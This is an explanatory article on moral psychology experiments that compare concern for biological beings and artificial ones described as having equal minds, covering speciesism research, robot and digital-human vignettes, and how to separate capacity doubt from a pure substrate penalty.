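# Experiments comparing biological and artificial beings with the same stated mental capacities

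## What a pure substrate penalty is and why it is hard to measure

Some experiments in moral psychology test whether people care less about a mind because it runs on a computer rather than on living neurons. Researchers describe a biological being and an artificial one with the same mental capacities, then ask participants to rate them or choose between them. A typical pair might be a woman who has burned her hand and is in severe pain, and a digital human that has burned its simulated hand. A digital human is a hypothetical computer simulation of a human brain and body in full detail. Participants read that its pain is exactly as bad as the woman's and will last exactly as long, and that a helper can stop only one of the two pains. They are then asked whose pain matters more, or whether neither does.

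Suppose most participants choose a woman over a computer simulation described as having the same mental capacities. Some may think that a mind on a computer counts for less. Others may not believe that the simulation feels anything, despite being told that it does, and others may assume that it has a backup. Only the first group is biased against minds that run on computers, but all three give the same answer.

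A mind's substrate is what it runs on, which is living neurons for the woman and computer hardware for the digital human. Sentience is the capacity to have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from consciousness, the broader capacity for any subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red. Moral concern is how much a person thinks a being's interests count for its own sake. Someone who protects a robot only because it was expensive has no moral concern for it. A vignette is the short written description that participants read before they judge or choose. A being's stated capacity is the mental capacity that the researchers give it in the vignette, and its believed capacity is the one a participant thinks it has after reading. Capacity doubt is the amount by which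 believed capacity falls short of stated capacity.

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, use the word substratism for prejudice against AIs because of their non-biological material. The word can also mean giving a being less moral concern because its substrate is not biological, whether or not that is a mistake, and this is the sense an experiment can test. In their survey of 300 Americans, substratism was among the strongest predictors of low moral consideration for AIs. This correlation does not show whether the people who scored high care less about a being because it runs on silicon or simply doubt that anything running on silicon can feel.

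### The parts of the gap

The total gap is the difference in moral concern between the biological and the artificial being when their stated capacities are equal. It has three parts:

total gap = part due to capacity doubt + part due to other assumed differences + pure substrate penalty

The pure substrate penalty is the penalty that would remain if participants believed the two beings had equal capacities and differed only in substrate. It is hard to measure because participants may read other differences into the story. They may assume that the woman was born and the digital human was built, that a company owns the digital human, or that an engineer can restore it from a copy after any harm. None of this follows from the substrate. A simulation could, for example, exist in a single copy and belong to nobody.

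In an invented example, Anna rates her moral concern from 0 to 100 and gives the woman 90 and the digital human 50, a gap of 40 points. On a separate scale, the vignette puts both beings' capacity for pain at 100, but Anna believes the digital human's is only 40, so her capacity doubt is 60. If each point of believed capacity adds 0.4 points to her concern, doubt accounts for 0.4 × 60 = 24 points of the gap, and full belief would raise her rating from 50 to 74. Learning that the digital human has no owner and no backup would raise it by another 10, to 84. The remaining 6 points are her pure substrate penalty. Ben gives the same two ratings, but he believes what he read about the pain and assumes very little else, so nearly all of his 40-point gap is pure substrate penalty.

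| Invented example (points of moral concern) | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the woman | 90 | 90 |
| Rating of the digital human | 50 | 50 |
| Total gap | 40 | 40 |
| Part due to capacity doubt | 24 | 0 |
| Part due to other assumed differences | 10 | 4 |
| Pure substrate penalty | 6 | 36 |

A researcher who collects only the two ratings cannot tell Anna from Ben.

The size of each part can depend on which difference the researcher removes first. Anna may not care whether an engineer can restore the digital human until she thinks it is conscious, and then she may care a good deal. Substrate can also affect her judgment indirectly, since she probably doubts the pain because it is supposed to happen on a computer. The 24 points due to that doubt still fall outside the pure penalty, because they would disappear if she came to believe the pain was real.

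### Speciesism research as the model

Psychologists who study attitudes to animals met this problem earlier. People value animals less than humans, but they also tend to think that animals are less intelligent and feel less. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) wanted to know whether species matters to people beyond these beliefs. They define speciesism as assigning different moral worth based on species membership, and they use the term to describe how people behave. Whether people ought to behave that way is a separate dispute, and Hopster (2019) notes in *The Speciesism Debate* that not all ethicists accept that favouring one's own species is a prejudice.

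In one of their studies, 140 Americans divided 100 points between two charities, one for severely mentally disabled humans and one for chimpanzees. For both, $10 would on average spare one individual a day of pain and suffering. The researchers donated $100 of real money in proportion to the answers. On average, participants gave 72.46 points to the humans and 27.54 to the chimpanzees. They later rated both groups' intelligence and capacity for pain and fear from 0 to 100, in a task that the researchers presented as a biology quiz, asking for accuracy. They rated the chimpanzees clearly higher on intelligence (66.84 against 54.14) and about equal on suffering (91.92 against 89.96). So participants gave most of the points to the group they considered less intelligent and no more able to suffer.

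That is good evidence against the idea that people rank beings by perceived mind alone. But beliefs about minds still mattered. The intelligence and suffering ratings explained 17 per cent of the variation in how participants split the points, beyond what their demographics and general social attitudes explained. Scores on a questionnaire about speciesist attitudes then explained another 7 per cent.

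The result is weaker evidence that species itself made the difference, because severely disabled humans and chimpanzees differ in many real ways that the study's ratings didn't cover. A disabled person usually has parents, and perhaps siblings, who suffer too. Donors may think a society owes its own members care, or hope medicine will one day help disabled people, and they may picture the chimpanzees as getting along well enough in a forest. The averages also hide wide variation in ratings of the disabled humans' intelligence, so some donors may well have thought them more intelligent than the chimpanzees.

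In a later study, *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues tried to remove the differences by telling participants that the beings' capacities were equal. They described cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees at two levels of ability, stressing that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had "the exact same mental capacities" and that all of them were equally capable of pain. Participants first rated the beings' minds, then considered dilemmas in which two individuals had a lethal disease and there was medicine for only one. The team excluded from the analysis 41 people who had rated chimpanzees' mental capacities five or more points below those of humans at the same level. Among the remaining 250, 77 to 78 per cent favoured the human over the chimpanzee at the same level, and about a fifth called the two choices equally right. Even when the chimpanzee had the higher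 capacities, 66 per cent favoured the human and only 13.6 per cent the chimpanzee. Including the excluded people did not change the pattern.

This design is a model for substrate studies. Researchers state that the minds are equal, check what participants believe, and test whether a gap remains. A gap did remain here, but the team concede that participants could have taken "the same" to mean equal overall and still credited the humans with, for example, better moral judgment. They think this unlikely because the wording was so explicit. In a follow-up with technologically enhanced animals, the preference shrank but did not disappear: 70 per cent favoured the human when capacities were equal, and 53.3 per cent did when the chimpanzee's were higher.

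In the same paper, 48 per cent of participants favoured the patient with the higher capacities when both patients were chimpanzees, but only 32.4 per cent did when both were human. Mental capacity thus seems to increase concern for an animal more than for a human. If artificial beings resemble animals in this respect, the same amount of doubt about mental capacity will reduce concern for a digital human more than it would for the woman. Some of the gap that appears to come from honest doubt will then reflect unequal treatment.

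The choice of nonhuman also matters. In another study in *Humans first*, the researchers compared humans with either monkeys or invented extraterrestrials called Atlans, again with basic or advanced minds. Averaged over the dilemmas, 85.3 per cent of participants put humans ahead of monkeys, but only 55 to 60 per cent put them ahead of Atlans. A simple preference for humans over everything else would not produce that difference. People may have a lower regard for monkeys in particular, or they may find a clever alien easier to believe in than a clever monkey. The researchers did not collect ratings of each individual's mind in that study, so they could not separate the two explanations.

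The most recent design goes furthest in giving both beings the same history. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, told American and Spanish participants that a magical snowfall long ago had made some humans and some monkeys very smart and others much less so, and that their descendants had inherited the change. All of them felt pain and emotion equally, and all could easily survive on their own, so participants had no reason to think one needed help more. Children aged 6 to 10 were less likely than adults to save the human, even when the monkey was exactly as smart. The facts alone can't easily explain this age difference, since children and adults read the same ones, although participants may have answered questions about the story correctly without believing it.

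Participants' beliefs about a being can differ considerably from what the text tells them, as an experiment about unconscious patients showed. In *Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) told one group of participants about people in a persistent vegetative state who had permanently lost the capacity for happiness or pain and would "never feel anything". When asked how much such a patient would suffer if harmed, the group gave an average of 3.32 on a scale from 1 (no suffering at all) to 9. The answers were widely spread, so many participants probably believed the description while others credited the patients with more feeling than the text allowed. With a digital human, participants would probably make the opposite error and credit it with less feeling than the text states. That error would probably be larger, because a statement about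 the inner life of a simulation is unlikely to be more convincing than one about a real medical condition.

How much people care about a being may also affect what they believe about its mind. In the charity study, people with stronger speciesist attitudes rated animals lower on intelligence and capacity to suffer, but Caviola and colleagues could not tell which caused which. Similarly, someone who does not want to care about digital humans has a motive to decide that they feel nothing. The decomposition shows how much of the gap is explained by beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are sincere.

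The size of the penalty may also depend on the type of harm. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, Myers, Preston and Sanborn compared judgments of torture with judgments of killing. Differences in perceived mind explained part of the contrast between humans and animals. Beyond that, they found that speciesism made people much more concerned to prevent human deaths, but raised their concern about human suffering far less. A penalty measured with burned hands may therefore be smaller than one measured with deaths.

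Even a gap that doubt does not explain could have more than one cause. In *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues distinguish the view that everyone should put their own species first, so that a chimpanzee should save chimpanzees, from the view that humans have greater worth, whoever is choosing. Many participants held the first view and some leaned towards the second. A pure substrate penalty could likewise reflect loyalty to one's own kind or a belief that biological minds rank higher, and answers to the burned-hand question do not show which.

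Substrate studies use these methods too, but face a different mix of difficulties. Nearly everyone accepts that a chimpanzee can suffer, so doubt about this is a smaller problem in speciesism research than the real differences between species. A digital human can match a biological human in every respect except what it runs on, which removes most of the real differences. But nobody has met a digital human, and whether one could feel anything is an open question, so doubt is a bigger problem in substrate studies.

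### The dispute over equal minds

The vignette asks participants to accept that a digital human can feel pain, which philosophers and scientists dispute. According to substrate neutrality, also called substrate independence, things can be conscious regardless of what they are made of or whether they are alive. Fernandez and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1960s work on multiple realisability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in different materials. They contrast it with biological essentialism, the view that only living things can be conscious, for which they cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, among others. Essentialists point to biological structures, such as the proteins of nerve cells, or to processes such as metabolism. A simulation of metabolism does not metabolise anything, so on a strict version of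 this view the digital human feels no pain, however faithful the copy.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend a view of this second kind. They call substrate independence "a debatable metaphysical hypothesis, not a scientific fact" and hold that there can be no subject of experience without a living body that maintains itself. In their vignette-like test case, an AI that pleads for its life and an infant born at 36 weeks depend on a single plug, and only one of them can stay connected. They would unplug the AI because, they argue, it has no experiences to lose. On a rating scale that answer would look like an extreme substrate penalty, but in the decomposition the gap could consist entirely of capacity doubt.

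They also object to the stipulation itself. They argue that words like "suffering" get their meaning from the shared life of biological beings, and that declaring an AI to have its own kind of suffering separates the word from the use that gives it meaning. One could make the same declaration about a rock with a smiley face painted on it.

A participant who thinks like this cannot simply accept the text. She may answer from her own beliefs and rate the digital human near zero, or she may play along and rate a being she considers impossible, and researchers cannot tell from her rating which she did. Someone who accepts substrate neutrality may also doubt the text, since she can believe that a computer could be conscious in principle and still suspect that this one is not. The pure substrate penalty is how much less concern a participant has for a digital human that really does feel the woman's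 pain than for the woman herself. A committed essentialist may not even have a settled view about such a digital human, which she thinks could never exist.

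## Choosing the beings to compare

Besides the woman and the digital human, a researcher could compare a man with a humanoid robot, a pig with a simulation of the same pig, or a living alien with a thinking machine. The choice of pair largely determines which differences besides substrate can add to the total gap.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* sets out the Difference Test, which requires anyone who gives one type of being more moral concern than another to point to a relevant difference between them. A participant who favours the woman could point to at least six such differences without mentioning the physical basis of her mind.

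### Differences that come with being artificial

Species membership is the hardest of these to remove. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) studied reactions to imagined robots that look and think exactly like people. They attribute the bias they found to the robots not being members of *Homo sapiens*, and they suggest that biological make-up is an important cue to membership. A substrate study has to separate the effect of being non-biological from the effect of being non-human. A pig or an alien can be biological without being human, but it is less clear whether anything can be human without being biological. Some participants will think of a digital human as a person who lives on a computer. Others will think of it as a program that resembles a person, and they may deny it any extra concern they reserve for humans.

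People also build artificial beings, usually for a purpose. In interviews by De Freitas and colleagues, most participants preferred humans even to robots that matched them in every way, and many eventually cited biology as the reason. In one of the team's experiments, beliefs about a robot's lack of biological origins explained why participants denied it humanlike traits. Because the robot was neither born nor made of flesh, the result doesn't show which difference mattered. A human grown in a laboratory from engineered cells would be both manufactured and biological. A researcher could add one to the study to estimate how much of the gap between humans and robots is due to having been made.

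People usually own what they make or buy, so participants may assume that a digital human has an owner. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) describes an experiment by the psychologists Starmans and Friedman that compared a human, an alien and a robot. Participants judged whether someone could own the being and whether it was acceptable to treat it as property. Across this series of experiments, people were less likely to say that a being was owned if the text described it as autonomous, whichever kind of being it was. Apart from the effect of autonomy, they were also less likely to say this of a human than of any other kind of being. Substrate can't fully explain that difference, because the other beings included an alien and a human-like biological creation. Describing the digital human as autonomous should make participants less likely to assume that someone owns it.

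Appearance affects moral concern even when all the beings are artificial. *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences* reports an experiment in which 1,163 participants judged how wrong it would be to harm artificial beings whose descriptions varied randomly on 11 features. Each participant saw 26 descriptions on average. The capacities to express emotion and to make moral judgments had the largest effects, but a human-like physical body also raised concern. Because the features varied at random, the other listed features, such as emotional expression, do not explain the body's effect. A digital human has no physical body, so people may be somewhat less concerned about it for a reason unrelated to its hardware.

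Familiarity with existing machines may also affect ratings. Pauketat and Anthis found that people credited future AIs with more feeling than current ones, so participants may rate today's products if a vignette doesn't give a date. The word "robot" creates a similar problem. Harris and Anthis (2021) note in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* that to many people it implies a humanoid appearance or behaviour, although an artificial mind might exist entirely inside a computer.

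Software can be copied and backed up, which is hardly possible for bodies. If a digital human was backed up last night, its death may destroy only a day of memories. A backup does much less to excuse causing pain, because restoring it doesn't undo pain already felt. This difference is therefore less of a problem for vignettes about pain than for vignettes about killing.

### What each pair holds equal

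| Pair | What it can hold equal | What usually changes besides substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Human and humanoid robot | Appearance, movement, setting | Species membership, manufacture, ownership, familiarity |
| Human and digital human | Memories, personality, way of thinking | Physical body, ownership, copying and backup, perhaps species membership |
| Person before and after a mind upload | The same, plus life history and relationships | Physical body, copying and backup, doubts about whether the person survived |
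| Animal and its digital copy | Capacities; neither being is human | Physical body, manufacture, copying and backup |
| Biological alien and robot | Neither being is human | Manufacture, ownership, familiarity |

Whichever pair the researcher chooses, the two minds need to match in more than the capacity for pain. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) argue from a series of experiments that ordinary judgments of moral standing depend on two independent cues, experience (the capacity to feel pain and pleasure) and agency (the complexity of a being's thinking and way of life). A robot that suffers as much as a woman but has simpler thoughts and no plans could therefore receive less concern for reasons unrelated to its being artificial. Digital copies have an advantage because a full simulation reproduces the original's thinking as well as its pain.

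With humanoid robots, a researcher can hold appearance fixed by changing only the label on a photograph. De Freitas and colleagues did this with 204 participants. Two groups saw photographs from the same set of people, but one group read that the photograph showed a human and the other that it showed an advanced humanoid robot. A third group saw one of today's imperfect robots. To make the labels believable, the team first showed everyone a video of an unusually realistic robot head. Participants expected to feel less comfortable with the supposed advanced robot than with the human, but more comfortable than with today's robots.

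Appearance cannot explain that difference, but the label "robot" still changes species membership, manufacture and ownership together. The team also asked about comfort, which is not the same as moral concern. A person might feel uneasy about a machine that passes for human and still think hurting it is wrong.

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, also matched the beings' movement and treatment. The video company Corridor Digital had filmed people tormenting an actor in a motion-capture suit, then replaced him on screen with a computer-generated robot, so both versions showed the same kicks and insults. Participants watched 14 clips of abuse, followed by two in which the victim fought back, in either the human or the robot version. They rated the behaviour in each clip on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required".

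The analysis included 59 people who had watched the human and 68 who had watched the robot. The two groups found the abuse about equally unacceptable, with average ratings of 2.40 for the human victim and 2.53 for the robot (p = .275, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one). Bartneck and Keijsers think participants saw the robot as humanlike, since people who believed it could feel nothing should have minded the abuse less.

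Participants' ratings of the bullies' behaviour don't necessarily show concern for the robot, because someone can condemn kicking it as a sign of bad character or as damage to expensive equipment. Harris reports that Bartneck took the first view in a radio interview, saying that the robot wouldn't care and that cruelty to it reflects badly on us. The experimenters also never told participants whether the robot was sentient, so the stated capacities were not equal.

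Of the 34 people they also excluded for finding the clips unrealistic, 23 had watched the real actor and 11 the animated robot. When all the excluded people were included, the averages were 2.41 and 2.61 (p = .076), so a small bias is possible.

Participants did judge the human and the robot differently when the victim fought back. They rated the human's retaliation 3.74 on average and the robot's 2.99 (p = .003), a difference statistically explained by their seeing the same blows as more abusive when they came from the robot. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people may give robots the same protection from harm as humans but not the same right to defend themselves. Whether matched footage shows a gap can therefore depend on which judgment participants are asked to make.

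A digital human cannot appear in the same footage as a living person, but it can have a closer connection to one. In a mind-upload vignette, a computer takes over running a particular living person's mind, so both beings have the same childhood, friends and name. However, some participants will think that the person died during the procedure and that the computer now runs an impostor. Others may object to the procedure and rate the upload lower because of it. A low rating could then reflect a view about personal identity rather than about hardware.

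If an animal is compared with its digital copy, neither being is human, so being human can't explain a difference in how people respond to them. Robot doubles of real animals, such as koalas, serve a similar purpose. Using a farm pig also helps control for ownership, because the biological pig already has an owner. But many people have little concern for pigs to begin with, which leaves less room for a difference between the pig and its copy.

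### Crossing the body with the brain

In an ordinary comparison of a human with a robot, the body and the brain change together. The philosopher Bryce Huebner varied them separately in two experiments published in 2010. Each participant read about one of four beings, which had either a human or a robot body and either a human brain or a CPU (a computer's central processor). In the first experiment, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the being believed something, for example that 2+2=4, and that it felt pain. In the second, he asked about an emotion instead of pain and collected 109 new answers to the belief question.

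| Being | People in first experiment | Pain, compared with the ordinary human | People in second experiment | Emotion, compared with the ordinary human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human body, human brain | 22 | – | 27 | – |
| Human body, CPU | 25 | Lower (p = .014) | 28 | Lower (p = .041) |
| Robot body, human brain | 23 | Lower (p = .027) | 26 | No clear difference |
| Robot body, CPU | 25 | Lower (p < .001) | 28 | Lower (p = .004) |

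People were about equally willing to ascribe the belief to all four beings. They ascribed pain more readily to the human with a human brain than to each of the other three, which did not clearly differ from one another. Still, in both mixed cases, more people agreed than disagreed that the being felt pain. Of the 25 people who read about the human with a CPU, 11 agreed, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. For the robot with a human brain, 9 agreed, 7 disagreed and 7 did neither.

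If Huebner had used only the ordinary human and the full robot, he would have found one large difference without being able to separate the effect of the brain from that of the body. By including mixed beings, he found that replacing either part was enough to make people doubt the pain. The robot with a human brain is especially useful for a substrate study because its mind runs on living neurons. Participants were still less sure that it could feel pain, so some of the doubt about an ordinary robot must come from something other than its processor, most likely its body. A researcher who compared only a woman with a metal robot would have attributed that doubt to substrate.

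For emotion, the two beings with CPUs again scored below the ordinary human, but the robot with a human brain no longer clearly did. This is weak evidence that people tie emotion more closely to the brain and pain to the whole body, because the groups were small and the two mixed beings did not clearly differ from each other.

The evidence for a contrast between believing and feeling is also weaker than it looks. Ratings varied clearly across the four beings for pain but not for belief, which does not establish that the two patterns differ. The direct test of that difference was not significant (p = .130), and neither was the corresponding test for emotion (p = .159).

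Huebner's main experiments measured what people believe about minds, so they bear on capacity doubt but not on moral concern. In unpublished work, he and the philosopher Jesse Prinz asked participants to judge a scientist who switches off an android that looks and behaves like an ordinary human, and erases its program without asking permission. On a scale from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (morally forbidden), the average rating was 3.10 among participants who read that the android could feel pain and 3.21 among those who read that it had emotions. Both averages lean towards permissible. But no participants read about a scientist killing a human, so we can't calculate a gap between judgments about the android and about a human.

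Crossing also creates beings that need explaining. If a human body has a CPU in its head, participants will wonder what happened to the brain, and explaining that it was surgically replaced gives them another difference to react to. A stranger combination may separate two causes better but be harder to believe.

### Using imaginary aliens

Participants already have opinions about humans and robots, but not about a species the researcher has just invented. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, used invented species to test features one at a time. In three experiments, they told 652 adults about scientists who had discovered several species on a distant planet and sorted them into pairs. The species in each pair differed only in one or two stated facts. Participants described the difference in their own words, chose which of two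 groups to save from a fire, and rated how conscious each species was.

One group in the fire, such as the aliens with the more human-like biology, always had 10 members. The size of the other group changed from one participant to the next, growing by one if the last participant had saved the group of 10 and shrinking by one if not. Its size eventually hovered around the point where people treated the two groups as equally worth saving.

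In the second experiment, participants valued 10 aliens whose genes had the same building blocks as human DNA about as much as 12 aliens whose genes did not. They valued 10 aliens with red blood about as much as 11 with yellow blood. A mental ability made a larger difference, with 10 aliens that could distinguish very similar shades of red valued about as much as 16 that could not. Participants also rated the aliens with human-like DNA or red blood as more conscious, although the text gave them no reason to. So using invented species removes preconceptions about particular beings, but people still generally assume that beings with more human-like biology have more human-like minds.

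In a further experiment with 502 people, Mazor and colleagues tried to remove that assumption. A fire threatened 11 green-blooded, 10 red-blooded and 10 yellow-blooded aliens, whose species differed only in blood colour. Half of the participants read that all three species were equally conscious and experienced the world in exactly the same way. Of these 251 people, 29 saved the red-blooded group and 4 saved the yellow-blooded one. The other half read only that the aliens' blood had the same temperature, and 23 of them chose the red-blooded group. Stating equal consciousness therefore did not noticeably reduce the preference for red blood over yellow.

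Only a small minority showed this preference, however. In the equal-consciousness half, 218 people (87 per cent) saved the largest group. The comprehension question covered only how the species differed, so the 29 may have understood the statement about consciousness without believing it.

All of these aliens were biological, so the experiments test likeness to human biology, not substrate. A researcher could easily extend the method to substrate by describing two species that evolved on the same planet, one with a brain of living cells and the other with a brain of mineral circuits. The description would specify that nobody built or owns either species and that neither can make backups. This would remove more of the unwanted differences than any pair involving a human. However, participants may think of the mineral species as simply another form of life. An absence of bias against it would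 then show that people don't mind silicon, but they might still mind machines.

### Separating species from substrate

Crossing works for species and substrate just as it does for body and brain. The researcher describes four beings: a human, a digital human, a pig and a digital pig. Each digital being has the same stated capacities as its original. Suppose that participants rate their moral concern for all four from 0 to 100, with these invented averages:

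| | Biological | Digital | Substrate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Pig | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Species effect | 42 | 28 | |

Subtracting across a row gives the substrate effect, which is 30 points for humans and 16 for pigs, or 23 on average. Subtracting down a column gives the species effect, 42 points between the biological beings and 28 between the digital ones, with an average of 35. The interaction is the difference between the two substrate effects:

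interaction = (90 − 60) − (48 − 32) = 14

Subtracting the two species effects gives the same answer, since 42 − 28 is also 14. If the interaction were zero, a human and a pig would lose the same number of points by being digital. Here the human loses more, so the average loss of 23 points is too low for the human and too high for the pig.

The species effect may partly reflect intelligence, because humans and pigs differ in both. To estimate the effect of species alone, the researcher would have to give the pig human capacities, as Caviola and colleagues did with their enhanced animals. The substrate effects don't have this problem, because each compares a being with its own copy. They are still total gaps, so they include the effect of any doubt about whether the copies feel pain.

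One explanation of the interaction is that people give extra concern to fellow humans and don't regard the digital human as fully one of them. The digital human would then lose 16 points for being digital, as the pig does, and another 14 for no longer counting as human. If so, the comparison between pigs gives the better estimate of the effect of substrate, and a study with only humans would give an estimate nearly twice as large.

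A simpler explanation also fits the numbers. Both digital beings receive exactly two-thirds of the concern that their originals do, so people may just reduce their concern by a third for anything digital. The human's score drops by more points because it started higher.

Adding an animal that people care about deeply would help to decide between these explanations. If participants gave a pet dog 81 points, the digital dog should lose 27 under a one-third discount. If the extra loss comes from no longer counting as human, the digital dog should lose only about 16, like the pig.

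Doubt about digital minds can also hide an interaction. If capacity matters more for pigs than for humans, as it did for chimpanzees, the same doubt could lower the digital pig's rating more than the digital human's. This could cancel out the effect of the digital human's loss of human status, leaving an interaction of zero. The result would look like a uniform substrate effect even though the human and the pig had lost points for different reasons.

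## Describing the same mental capacities in each being

After choosing the two beings, the researcher has to tell participants that the beings' minds are equal. The researcher can write that the beings behave alike, make the stronger claim that their internal mechanisms work alike, or make the strongest claim, that they feel alike.

| What the text makes equal | Sample sentence | What a reasonable reader may still doubt |
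|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | When the digital human burns her hand, she cries out and pulls it away just as the woman does. | Whether the digital human feels anything, since an actor can cry out without pain |
| Internal mechanisms | For every neuron in the woman's brain, the program has a part that responds to the same signals in the same way. | Whether the right pattern of signals is enough for a feeling, or living tissue is needed too |
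| Feelings | The burn hurts the digital human exactly as much as it hurts the woman. | Whether that could ever be true, and whether equal pain does the two of them equal harm |

Only the last sentence states a capacity for pain. The other two leave readers to infer it, and readers who don't infer it haven't contradicted the text. A total gap in moral concern requires equal stated capacities, so a gap that follows either of those two sentences is not yet a total gap.

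In 2009 Sytsma and Machery criticised studies that compared groups, such as companies, with individual people, because the two differ in how they are organised and how they behave. They argued that experimenters should, at a minimum, give the beings equivalent descriptions in both respects. A substrate study can meet this standard by matching behaviour and mechanisms, without telling participants that the artificial being feels pain.

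### Equal behaviour

In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) tested whether people accept nomological behaviourism, the view that the laws of nature guarantee that any two beings with the same dispositions to outward behaviour have the same conscious experiences.

Participants read about Kymoto, a Japanese company that had built robot babies so that teenagers could practise looking after a newborn. The robots were made of steel and silicon and had chips where a baby has neurons. Even someone who cared for one all day could not tell it from a real baby. It cried if pinched, wrinkled its nose when a fly landed on it, and needed a clean nappy after drinking milk. Kymoto had earlier made equally convincing robot copies of a koala, a praying mantis and a Venus flytrap.

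Each participant judged all four pairs. In the newborn pair, Jane was an ordinary two-week-old baby and Jane-R was her robot double. A bee stung them both, a fly landed on each one's nose, they were both in the sun on a warm day, and someone pressed on an arm of each. After each event, participants rated how much they agreed that the robot, and then the baby, felt the matching sensation (pain, an itch, warmth or pressure), from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

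Of 100 recruits, 81 answered all the comprehension questions correctly. They credited the organisms with far more sensation than the robots, F(1, 80) = 249.36, p < .001. The effect size, partial eta squared, was .757. This is the variation that a factor explains, as a share of that variation plus the unexplained variation in the same comparison, and here it follows directly from the test result:

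partial eta squared = 249.36 / (249.36 + 80) = .757

The remaining quarter reflects disagreement between participants about the size of the difference, so the statistic measures how consistent the difference was, not how many points on the scale it covered. Ratings also varied with the kind of organism (.427) and the sensation (.253).

McLaughlin and Rose also asked participants whether the robot and the organism were very different in material and internal structure. They report that "97.5% (72/81)" said yes, but these figures are inconsistent, because 72 out of 81 is 88.9 per cent and 97.5 per cent would be 79 people. On either figure, most participants noticed the difference.

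More people ascribed the sensations to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby, even though the robot does everything that a newborn does in a day and the flytrap cannot cry or wrinkle its nose. McLaughlin and Rose describe this difference as a trend in their graphs and report no separate test of it. They suggest that people think of a plant as made of material more like their own.

After the same exclusions, 170 of the 200 people in their second study remained. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who solved all three tended to show more disbelief in robot feelings, though they should have shown less if that disbelief were only a snap reaction. The effect was small, and its printed statistics are inconsistent, since the test result implies an effect size of about .030 but the paper reports .017.

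Describing two beings as behaving identically does not make people believe that they have the same mental capacities. Behaviour is only evidence of a feeling, and how strong the evidence is depends on what else could have caused the behaviour. A baby's cry suggests pain because pain is a usual cause of crying. In the Kymoto story, the robot's cry has another possible cause, because a company designed the robot to imitate a baby. The imitation is so thorough that the robot turns milk into a substance that looks and smells like faeces. Someone with no prejudice against silicon could reasonably conclude that the robot, Jane-R, feels nothing. Vignettes about robots that pass as human have the same problem, because passing is also a matter of behaviour.

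This also makes it hard to say how much of the disbelief was due to silicon. The robots differed from the organisms in material, but also in being manufactured and designed to fool people. Participants always rated the robot first and its living counterpart immediately afterwards, which may have increased the difference between the ratings. In the first study, 22 per cent of participants did not think the scenario was possible, and in the second, 26 per cent did not.

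Like Huebner's main experiments, these measured the sensation participants ascribed to each being, not their moral concern for it. Participants were not asked how wrong it would be to hurt Jane-R, or whether to save her or Jane. McLaughlin and Rose hold that mental abilities alone confer moral status, and they would not worry about the welfare of a silicon baby because they think it would feel nothing. Like Bekkers and Ciaunica, they could put the living being first without applying a pure substrate penalty.

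### Equal mechanisms

Describing what happens inside the artificial being gives readers a better reason to believe it is in pain, and functionalists will find that reason conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the doctrine that a state is a pain because of the role it plays in a cognitive system, not because of what the system is made of. If a burn puts the program into a state that causes distress, a wish for relief and a later fear of hot pans, then on this view the program is in pain.

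Researchers dispute whether ordinary people reason like functionalists, and much of the evidence comes from experiments about a fictional robot called Jimmy, who has wheels, a video camera and two grasping arms. Sytsma recounts in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that he and Machery found people tend to accept that Jimmy sees red but deny that he feels pain. Their explanation was that people deny him states with valence, meaning states that are pleasant or unpleasant for whoever has them.

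Buckwalter and Phelan (2013) challenged that explanation in *Function and Feeling Machines* with two experiments about a simple robot, one on smells and one on felt emotions. They found that people's answers depended on what they assumed about the robot's functions, not on valence. Phelan summarises the wider project in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, a post on The Brains Blog. He reports that people willingly ascribe experiences to robots if the description brings the right functions to mind. He and Buckwalter also found that people were no less willing to ascribe happiness and anger to a ghost than to his living human counterpart, provided that the ghost's emotions had the appropriate causes and effects.

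These results and those of the Kymoto studies can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. McLaughlin and Rose told participants that the robots' internal structure was very different from a baby's. Participants could suppose that nothing inside Jane-R played the functional role of pain, and that the sting only triggered a recording of a cry. A functionalist who supposed this would also doubt that Jane-R felt pain. McLaughlin and Rose leave open whether people think material matters in itself or only because it affects how a being functions.

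Several earlier experiments appeared to show that people ascribe a feeling to a being only if it has a body as well as the right functions. In *Attribution functionalism*, Phelan (2026) argues from two new studies that the key experiments confounded body and function, because the being with the body also seemed able to do more. He therefore sees little compelling evidence against the view that information about function alone guides people's judgments. If he is right, a good description of equal mechanisms should remove most capacity doubt.

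That result is encouraging for vignette writers, but the ghost is a weak precedent for a digital human. Readers know from other stories that a ghost keeps the dead person's mind, so they may credit the ghost with emotions for that reason and not because of any causes and effects in the text. They may also attribute happiness and anger more readily than physical pain. Comparing a human with a neuron-by-neuron copy would be a more direct test.

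Eric Thomson, commenting on the Brains Blog post, objected instead that people may treat causes and effects as evidence that someone is in pain without thinking that pain consists of them. A grandmother whose stomach hurts identifies the pain by feeling it, not by its causal role. This distinction matters to the philosophical theory but much less to a vignette, which is meant to increase the capacity readers attribute to a being, and evidence can do that. However, readers can accept the whole description of the mechanisms and still think the feeling might be missing.

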